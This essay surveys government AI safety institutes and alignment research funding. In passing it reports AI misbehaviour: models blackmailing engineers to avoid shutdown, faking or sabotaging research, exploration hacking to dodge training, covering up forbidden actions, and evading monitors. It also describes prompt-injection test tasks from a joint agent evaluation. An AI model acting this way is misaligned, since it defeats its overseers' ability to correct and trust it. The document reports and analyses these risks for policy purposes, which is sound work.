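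The next step, which takes up much of the work, is to restate a gap so that a specialist who has never worked on AI safety can tackle it. For example, "Can we trust a machine cleverer than us?" can be restated for a complexity theorist, who studies how much computation problems require, as whether a judge with limited time can be sure of reaching a correct verdict after hearing two much more powerful debaters. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), a talk by a member of the team, presents the method as a way for many people to work in parallel, with proofs and experiments to check each piece. AISI then looks for people with the right expertise and funds them. In 2025 the team thought that the number of theorists working on alignment could grow tenfold on the problems already listed, since most of those problems do not depend on one another.

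### A worked example: safety through debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send in a question, let the agent run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks to produce, and then reset the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results, and that nobody at the company is skilled enough to notice.

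The proposed remedy is to train the agent by debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judges, and the verdict determines each system's reward. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Following every argument and reply would take far too long, so the debaters follow a single line of argument and the human judges only the last small point. The sketch compares this with Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though it follows only one of the possible continuations.

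The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game close to as well as possible.
2. When both sides play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the company goes on training the system with debates about its real work.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

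The fourth claim depends largely on counting errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and gets one in a thousand wrong, so it makes about 10 errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is deliberate and as harmful as possible. Even then, the agent will almost certainly fall short if a convincing piece of sabotage needs 50 bad actions. The argument fails if sabotage needs only five, or if the agent can carry a plan over from one reset to the next.

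Buhl and colleagues also express the reasoning as a bound on the total harm, compared with a perfectly aligned system:

total loss ≲ ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the largest loss any single decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining, measured in decisions, T is the total number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision, ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate, because continued training corrects faults. The second term, the remaining error rate multiplied by the largest loss from one decision, stays the same however many decisions are made. The argument therefore works only where no single decision can do much damage, which rules out an agent in control of a power grid.

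The second claim has a problem that has been known for years. A dishonest debater can break a false statement into many steps, one of them wrong, so that neither side can find the flaw in any reasonable time. According to UK AISI, the dishonest side can construct such an argument in polynomial time, while the honest side would need exponential time to refute it. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 2,500 steps (50²) to build the argument and about a million billion (2^50) to refute it.

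AISI's researchers responded with a new set of rules called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. The rewards are designed to make arguments that are too tangled to answer a losing strategy. The rules work only if the final answer is stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities do not reverse it. Otherwise the procedure returns no answer, which is safe but not very useful. Overcoming this limitation is also a problem for mathematicians. Some areas of theory already have theorems on how to turn an unstable computation into a stable one, and the team would like similar results for arguments in ordinary language.

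Errors by human judges are another difficulty. Random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, but a bias that all judges share will not, and a clever debater could learn to exploit it. One reader of the team's post objected that if you model people in enough detail, every error is systematic, so this part of the problem could become as large as the whole. The team replied that it would assume only that judges are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions, which is still a large assumption about people. The protocol could then check whether errors in that share could reverse the result, and report uncertainty if so.

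Buhl and colleagues do not rank the four claims, but the first looks weakest. Training of this kind can reinforce only what a system tries. A model could avoid certain strong arguments to keep training from changing it. Training would then never reward those arguments, and the model's progress would level off as if it had nothing left to learn. This is called exploration hacking. The company would need evidence that the model has not held back, which the sketch calls exploration guarantees. Buhl and colleagues describe the lack of these guarantees as "a major gap". One of the tests they suggest is to freeze the first debater and train its opponent further. If the first debater's rewards barely fall, it was probably already playing near its best. But they call the claim that exploration hacking is the main concern "mostly a hunch". The other claims also depend on the first. The second, for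 example, gives assurance only if the system really does play almost perfectly.

The debate sketch concludes that its argument is "not that strong with current techniques". Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, complain more generally that safety cases for frontier AI have mostly relied on checking, at the end, whether anyone can find a fault. In their field, a safety case covers a system from its design until it is scrapped. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. The debate sketch partly addresses this complaint, because its main evidence concerns how the company trained the model. But it starts from a pre-trained model and includes almost nothing about how the developer should have made that model.

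### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million, pays outside researchers to fill gaps like these. Its funding had grown to £27 million by February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that 101 proposals were shortlisted and 60 (about one in 13 applications) were funded. The successful projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

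Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also offers computing power, advice from the institute's researchers and introductions to private investors. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000. That is a substantial sum in mathematics, where the main cost is people's time, but a small one for training large models.

The money comes from governments, companies and charitable funders. The public funders include AISI, UK Research and Innovation (the country's main public funder of research), ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds riskier projects), and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI also contribute. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, which raises a question about independence from donors. The charitable funders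 include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

UK AISI planned to recruit researchers from other fields, and the projects show that it did. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their questions is what a system should remember and what its designers should make it forget, a choice employers don't have with human employees. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. With current optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to steer training towards better-behaved models. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a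 system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, though UK AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

It is not obvious that theory should be funded first. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of safety and security research for importance and tractability. The areas near the top included how abilities emerge as models grow, evaluations for weapons-related knowledge and for deception, and the monitoring of AI agents. Much of this work is measurement, which weakens the case for moving money from testing to remedies. The survey gives only rough guidance, though, because 53 people is a small sample for ranking so many areas, and because tractability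 scores favour subjects where the next experiment is obvious, as it often is in testing and seldom is in theory.

The government promised in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI was telling applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI. It mentions testing, research and technical standards but not alignment grants. Some of the money may still reach outside researchers. But a mathematician who moved into alignment because of the first round can't plan a career around that possibility, and the method depends on such people staying in the field.

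### ARIA changes course

ARIA had been making a larger bet on a single approach. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* traces the programme to a thesis published in early 2024, which set out to show that frontier AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work. People would write a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world and what must never happen in it. An AI system would then propose a solution, with a proof that the solution stayed within those limits, and a simpler program would check the proof. The attraction is that people would have to trust only the checker and the description, not the AI system.

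ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to do the machine learning for this. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* records that up to five teams each had three and a half months of funding to prepare bids. ARIA cancelled the award very close to the application deadline. In an interview published in November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it did so because the programme's leadership had watched the last four or five frontier models improve at software research and now expected many of the abilities it had planned to pay for to arrive soon "by default". To the leadership, a dedicated machine learning team therefore seemed much less valuable than it had at the start, and it thought it more likely than not that it would select no team.

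The programme continues under a new director, Nora Ammann. ARIA has kept the existing contracts on the mathematical side and now aims for a broader set of tools for proving things about systems, which it plans to demonstrate in cybersecurity. The decision to cancel seems sensible, and it suggests that any public funder in this field should ask whether companies would soon produce the same thing without the grant. They would produce better machine learning anyway, but probably not a theory of when a model might be holding back in training, which does less to help them sell anything. AISI's Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 a project, already asks applicants for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding".

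AI systems that can do research make the test harder to apply, because alignment theory might also be developed by default. Buhl and colleagues anticipated this in 2025 and answered that people will need to understand alignment well enough to judge the solutions AI systems propose, especially if they suspect those systems of sabotage.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2024, relies on CIFAR, an established research organisation, to fund projects that academics propose, while the National Research Council carries out government-directed work. The institute and CIFAR also support the Alignment Project, so some Canadian money goes to researchers through AISI's selection process.

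### Whether alignment training works

The Alignment Project's grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge them by their results. The best available evidence on whether this kind of research works comes from companies, and it is mixed.

In an earlier study, Anthropic put models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training that behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on situations resembling the test improved scores on it, but the models did no better in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. The researchers then trained a model to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas.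 Its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the training never put the model itself in a dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut misbehaviour to less than a third of its previous rate.

This is encouraging because the training was so unlike the test. A model that had only memorised the right answers would not have improved so much. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught the reasoning behind the answers.

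Seven months later, another Anthropic team was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, had shifted from seeking a full understanding of neural networks to working on more immediate safety problems, partly because models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's judgement covers far more cases than one set of experiments, but it is a summary in a planning document rather than a measurement.

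OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* supports Lindsey's view. In midtraining, developers train a model on selected documents after most of its pre-training and before they teach it to reason and act. Documents about badly behaved AIs made OpenAI's model do worse on questions close to the documents' subject, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, training on documents about good AIs rather than bad ones made little difference.

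OpenAI's result does not quite contradict Anthropic's, because the models and the training that followed were different, and Anthropic's most striking improvement came from practice at giving advice, which OpenAI's experiment did not include. But it does show that anyone paying for alignment research should ask whether an improvement survives the large amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that developers now add. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which describes AI agents that devise and test better alignment training, reports "early positive signals" but acknowledges that nobody checked whether the improvements survive this further training. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), one of them from AISI, found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that frontier models were still sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experimental scenarios.

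Alignment training can work, sometimes surprisingly well, but nobody can yet predict when. This is a fair argument for more research but a weaker one for public money, because all the training experiments took place inside companies that have their own reasons to pay for them. Public funders could add most by repeating such experiments independently and by working on theory that would explain why Anthropic's training succeeded and OpenAI's failed.

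### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some critics worry that government money meant for safety will end up speeding up AI development. They have reason to worry, because training models on human preferences, which researchers developed partly for safety, also turned awkward text predictors into chatbots that people wanted to use.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave many models a range of capability tests, combined the scores into one measure of general ability, and compared it with the models' results on well-known safety tests. Many of the safety results correlated closely with general ability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. The paper recommended that safety researchers choose goals that are clearly separable from general ability. The correlation does not prove that safety research speeds up AI,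 but a funder who relies on the wrong test can't tell whether its money has improved safety or only general ability.

Later evidence partly counters that argument, because some kinds of safety now get worse as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less reliable for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A method that reveals what such a model is doing internally therefore improves safety in a way that building a larger model would not have.

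The concern applies more strongly to some of the work AISI funds. The Stanford project on optimisers will also test whether a change to the model's design can make training faster and improve performance. If debate worked, it would give developers a trustworthy reward signal for tasks too hard for people to mark, which they need to train more capable systems. Supporters of debate can answer that developers will train those systems anyway, and that rewarding correct answers is better than rewarding persuasive ones. That reply is reasonable for debate, but AISI would do better to assess the optimiser project's results on speed and predictability separately before it pays for more.

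### Whether AISI should be the funder

One can accept all of this and still think AISI should not hand out the money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's technical staff are its most critical asset and that it must not overstretch them. They give "becoming a research funder" as an example of what to avoid, because they think AISI should concentrate on things only it can do.

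AISI was already a funder when they wrote. Before the Alignment Project, it had chosen 20 projects on AI's risks to infrastructure and society for its Systemic Safety Grants, and had opened the Challenge Fund. But their concern about staff time is well founded. AISI's team assessed more than 800 applications, then worked with the shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets, and its researchers offer grant holders continuing support. All of this takes time that staff could otherwise spend testing models or writing safety cases.

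On the other hand, this view's method depends on the same people. An ordinary research council can organise peer review, but unless somebody had first drawn up the safety case, its reviewers would not know that a theorem about stability should take priority over a more elegant one. It makes sense for AISI to choose the problems and advise on the shortlist, while UK Research and Innovation or ARIA runs the competition and manages the grants. Both already contribute to the Alignment Project, and Canada's arrangement with CIFAR is a working example of this division. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something similar for research on verification and on tracing the actions of AI agents, with AISI helping to set priorities in partnership with ARIA.

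## The view that the work should serve national security and technical standards

The United States has given its testing body a narrower job than AISI has taken on. Since 2025, American officials have argued that government should measure threats to national security, help industry write voluntary standards, and leave wider questions about AI safety to others.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced its new name and mandate on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI was to be the industry's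 main government contact for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American models with foreign ones, check rival countries' models for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave), and argue abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

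The case for the policy is stronger than Lutnick's language suggests. Few people dispute that government should protect the country from attack, and it already has much of the relevant knowledge. CAISI is supposed to develop its tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. People in both parties want to know whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, but they disagree about what counts as a biased answer on immigration. An agency that ruled on such questions could lose half its support whenever a different party won the White House. Foreign models are another reason for government testing, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to report its own backdoors and few American companies would spend money looking for them.

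NIST's usual work is on standards. It can't compel companies to follow its guidance, but they may do so voluntarily if it helps customers compare products. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement asking for comments by March 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI tests were "only beginning to emerge". Another NIST publication argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and would give the same answers every time. Its score on those tasks is exactly 60%, but as an estimate of its score on all tasks of that kind, 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Testers who don't say which of these they are measuring can honestly report different uncertainties for the same result.

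The weak point of this view is its restriction to "demonstrable" risks. Somebody usually has to look for a risk before anyone can demonstrate it, so a centre with this restriction depends on others to find new ones. In June 2025 an official could reasonably have left out loss of control as too speculative. That omission was harder to defend after 2026, when AI agents acted against real people and organisations during one of AISI's own tests.

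### Safety research under other names

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, includes a good deal of what other governments call safety research. But the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in it, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

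*America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section on keeping the government "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". Under it, CAISI would evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The plan also promises to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which is broader than CAISI's mandate to address demonstrable risks.

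The plan's research proposals cover interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model and why it produced a particular output. A robust system keeps working properly when someone tries to make it fail. The White House proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, lead a development programme on all three with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also wanted to make them priorities in the next national plan for AI research, and proposed a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

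The argument for this work is mainly military. An officer can't safely rely on a system in combat if its developers can't explain or predict what it does. LawAI, a legal think tank, considered all three proposals useful for the security of frontier AI. IAPS, the think tank that surveyed specialists about research priorities, published a similar reaction from its researcher Joe O'Brien. He also wanted work on how AI agents interact, especially on problems that industry neglects.

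A person who worries about loss of control and a general who wants dependable equipment could therefore pay for much of the same research, though they would disagree about some of it. A defence agency has good reason to fund methods that make next year's systems reliable, but less reason to fund a theory of how people could supervise a system much more capable than themselves. It may also want to keep successful methods from rivals, whereas a method for preventing loss of control does more good if every developer can use it.

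Commentators disagreed about how much CAISI itself had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) argues that the focus shifted from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

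A briefing for a January 2026 hearing of the House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models, as its predecessor was set up to do. But the purpose of the tests had changed. In a presentation that March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading the use of AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Three of the five are about adoption or competition, and loss of control is not listed.

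### Why Britain changed a word

The UK had changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name four months before Lutnick's announcement. The British technology trade association techUK wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) that the new name came with a stronger focus on security risks, including those to national security. Ministers also had an economic reason. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, argued that the public would not have confidence in AI's potential unless the government dealt with its risks.

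When ministers announced the change, they said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This fits the removal of privacy, biased outputs and discrimination from its headings between 2023 and 2025. Ministers also gave the institute a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The announcement came three days after Vance's speech in Paris, so ministers may have acted partly to stay close to Washington, although they did not give this as a reason.

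AISI's work remained much broader than its new name implied. According to techUK, the May 2025 agenda still covered loss of control, social disruption and alignment as well as national security. AISI's spending on alignment grew after the name change, with the launch of the Alignment Project that July. "Security" is a reasonable word for research on loss of control, because control researchers treat a model much as a bank treats an employee who might steal. It fits other parts of the agenda less well, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

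The two governments therefore use similar words for different programmes. In Britain, security includes the danger that a model will do harm without being told to. CAISI's mandate concentrates on people and rival states that might use AI against the United States, and the US government would carry out the Action Plan's proposals on control largely through DARPA.

### CAISI in 2026

CAISI inherited agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, which gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. In 2026 NIST also reported a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without seeing all of it. Such tools might let a tester examine a company's model without either side revealing its secrets. Another agreement, with the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, was to help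 evaluate AI models during procurement. This could encourage companies to follow voluntary standards, since those that want to sell to the government have a reason to do well on its tests.

The tests CAISI described most fully in 2026 were of Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

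The assessment's main chart uses a scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If a model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 100 points ahead has odds of about 1.8 to 1, so it should solve 64% of them, and a model 400 points ahead should solve 91%. The same 400-point lead makes less visible difference on easy tasks. If the weaker model already solves 90%, the stronger one should solve about 99%.

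CAISI also tested whether attackers could jailbreak GLM-5.2, or hijack it by hiding instructions in something it reads as an agent, such as a web page. The model may be more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. But NIST (2026) noted that people who host the model themselves can still get round its safeguards, so the result is more useful to businesses worried about hijacking than to people worried about misuse.

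The centre's leadership was unstable when NIST released this assessment on 17 July. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

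In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework had still not been published. Secrecy is especially harmful to a voluntary framework, because developers who were not part of the discussions can't adopt rules they have never seen, and outsiders can't tell whether a company that claims to follow the rules really does.

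On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the order applied the existing legal definition of AI to the new term for the time being, so the new name does not limit the centre to work on machines cleverer than people. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost the same as Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI".

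Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report directly to him and his chief of staff. None of its four leaders comes from NIST; they run the intelligence community, the Federal Trade Commission, research and engineering at the Pentagon, and the federal personnel office.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that centre officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That account rests on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre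 more attention and perhaps more funding than its $10 million a year. The centre's narrow mandate was supposed to keep it out of politics, but had failed to do so by November.

The centre still publishes guidance on how to test models, but results from its own tests have become scarce. In August, only weeks after the GLM-5.2 assessment came out, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre has since published advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the amount a model adds to what a person can do. In late November, the centre's website still featured the July assessment among its news.

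### What needs to be secret

Secret results are hard to trust because nobody outside can find the mistakes. AISI gave its models too much access at the start of the Zero Energy test, but it admitted this, so readers could allow for it. If an unpublished test had the same fault, a minister might hear only that a model could defeat a company's defences. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from building on the work. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI both estimated that GLM-5.2 was as skilled at cyber tasks as leading closed models from February. That agreement makes both estimates more believable, and outsiders know about it only because both institutes published their results.

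The ABC News story compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because crash data does not help anyone cause a crash, while a report listing the laboratory problems a model could solve might help somebody make a pathogen. Criminals can also use a working jailbreak until the developer blocks it, or a newly discovered software flaw until people install the patch.

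Publishing even a simple ranking of models can be dangerous in some fields. A novice in biology often can't tell good advice from bad, and would learn a lot from an official finding that one downloadable model was reliable on viruses. A published cyber ranking reveals little, because a competent hacker can try several models and see which one breaks into a test machine.

This argument justifies withholding particular facts, but not whole reports. The contents of tests on biological and chemical weapons should stay secret, as should any classified knowledge used to write them. Jailbreaks and software flaws need temporary secrecy, usually until they are fixed. Test questions also need secrecy, to keep them out of training data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme NIST started in July 2026 that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere. Such a programme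 can publish its scoring rules and results immediately, and its questions once it stops using them.

Much of the rest can be public. Readers need to know which model the testers examined and when, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it made, how uncertain the score is and what went wrong. AISI published nearly all of this about GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable attackers it had tested. If publishing the score would itself be dangerous, as it might be in virology, an institute could disclose that it ran the test and what precautions it recommends, and give the full results to cleared officials, congressional committees or a trusted foreign institute.

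Methods rarely need to be secret either. The day after the Associated Press story appeared, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them, and invited public comment. Some attackers will read it, but defenders in thousands of organisations need a common vocabulary more than attackers do. Most research on alignment and interpretability can also be public, because results such as a theorem about honest debate are of little use to criminals. Control research is a partial exception. If a developer publishes exactly how it monitors its models, the description may end up in the training data of later models, which could use it to avoid detection.

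The U.S. Department of Commerce made the centre responsible for unclassified evaluations, so classification can't explain why the centre stopped publishing results. Some unclassified results are still sensitive, and companies may have asked for confidentiality in return for access. But the American approach depends on persuading companies to adopt standards voluntarily, and they have less reason to trust a standard if they can't see how models performed when its authors applied it.

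## The view that countries should share the work

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published two estimates of GLM-5.2's hacking skill. Most governments could not have produced either one, and people who want countries to share safety research start their argument from that fact.

The risks cross borders easily. A model built in California can help a fraudster in Lagos rob a pensioner in Munich. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that almost nine in ten notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States or China. Other governments mostly have to deal with models that foreign companies built under foreign rules. Developers may also leave a strict country for a laxer one.

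Few countries have the specialists, computing power and cooperation from developers needed to test these models. Germany, the largest economy in Europe, decided to set up an institute only in June 2026. Pralle, Frei and colleagues write in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026) that until the institute is fully built up, Germany's ability to anticipate these risks will depend substantially on what foreign institutes choose to share.

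An institute also loses little by sharing its findings. If it discovers a fault in a popular test, it is no worse off when nine other institutes stop using that test. This gives finance ministries a reason to leave the research to other countries and use their results. But countries don't all need the same research. A British institute has little reason to find out whether a model's safeguards work in Telugu, and it may not have staff who could check.

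### The network of institutes

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network followed the British and American institutes in dropping "safety" from its name, and the new name fairly describes what its members do together.

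The members run joint tests and try to agree on how to test. In February 2026 they published a list of points on which they agreed, which the American government also published through NIST. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members had not settled which findings to keep secret, or how to test a whole product, with its tools and filters, rather than the model inside it.

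The network completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers choosing tests, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities and finding faults in the test itself. Some members also wrote separately about the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian paper, which argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding dangerous test questions and details of jailbreaks. None of this is binding, but it is a start on the common standard that the British government found missing in 2023.

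Members also work in pairs. UK AISI reports that it tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI in July 2026, and that the model trailed the leading American closed models in cyber skills. The main country missing from the network is China, which builds most of the strongest open-weight models. Chinese institutions do similar work outside the network. For example, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own safety benchmark, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites.

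The institutes outside Britain and America differ a good deal in what they are for and how they work:

| Country | Mandate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Research on the risks of advanced AI | Funds academics through CIFAR; the National Research Council does government-directed work |
| Japan | Evaluation methods and guidance on safe use | A small office in a government IT agency coordinates ministries and publishes testing guides |
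| South Korea | Evaluation of AI risks and research on them | Works inside a state electronics laboratory; runs its own experiments |
| Singapore | The science of testing, especially across languages | A university centre that leads joint tests |
| India | Safety research suited to Indian languages and society | A central hub shares projects among universities and other partners; not in the network |
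| Australia | Understanding new capabilities and risks, and sharing what it learns | A government institute that relies heavily on foreign partners |
| France | Evaluation and security, including national security | Coordinates existing public laboratories and the cybersecurity agency |

Canada, France and India mostly organise people who already work elsewhere. This is a quick and cheap way to start, but it leaves a government with fewer testers of its own when a developer offers access to a new model for a few days. Australia was at an earlier stage. In a May announcement that promised joint research with AISI, the Australian Government (2026) described its institute as still being established.

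### Nine members test AI agents

The network's third joint test, published in July 2025, is the best evidence of what such cooperation can achieve. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission took part. The United States did not, although the testers used CAISI's version of one set of hacking tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The aim was to learn how to test agents, so the report does not name the models.

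Singapore led the work on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information. Its institute tested two models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B), on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, such as email and web search. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to send someone's private data or money to a third party. In others, the agent could leak information through carelessness, for example when asked to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

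Participating institutes then had people fluent in each language grade what the agents did. Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. In the previous exercise, where models only had to answer questions, the highest pass rates were about 99%.

These scores count incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. An agent could fail by committing fraud, refusing a harmless request or using a tool wrongly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent made mistakes in carrying them out. The French team concluded that an overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret, and that testers should report each kind of task separately.

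The differences between languages are also less certain than they look. Model A passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. With 156 tasks, the standard error of the English figure is:

√(0.571 × 0.429 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.04, or four percentage points

The Farsi figure has about the same error. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 5.6 points, so a gap of nearly ten points could be due to chance. The agents also attempted each task only once per language. Scores for identical work also differ within the report. The French team gives Model A's English pass rate as 60%, with no explanation of the difference.

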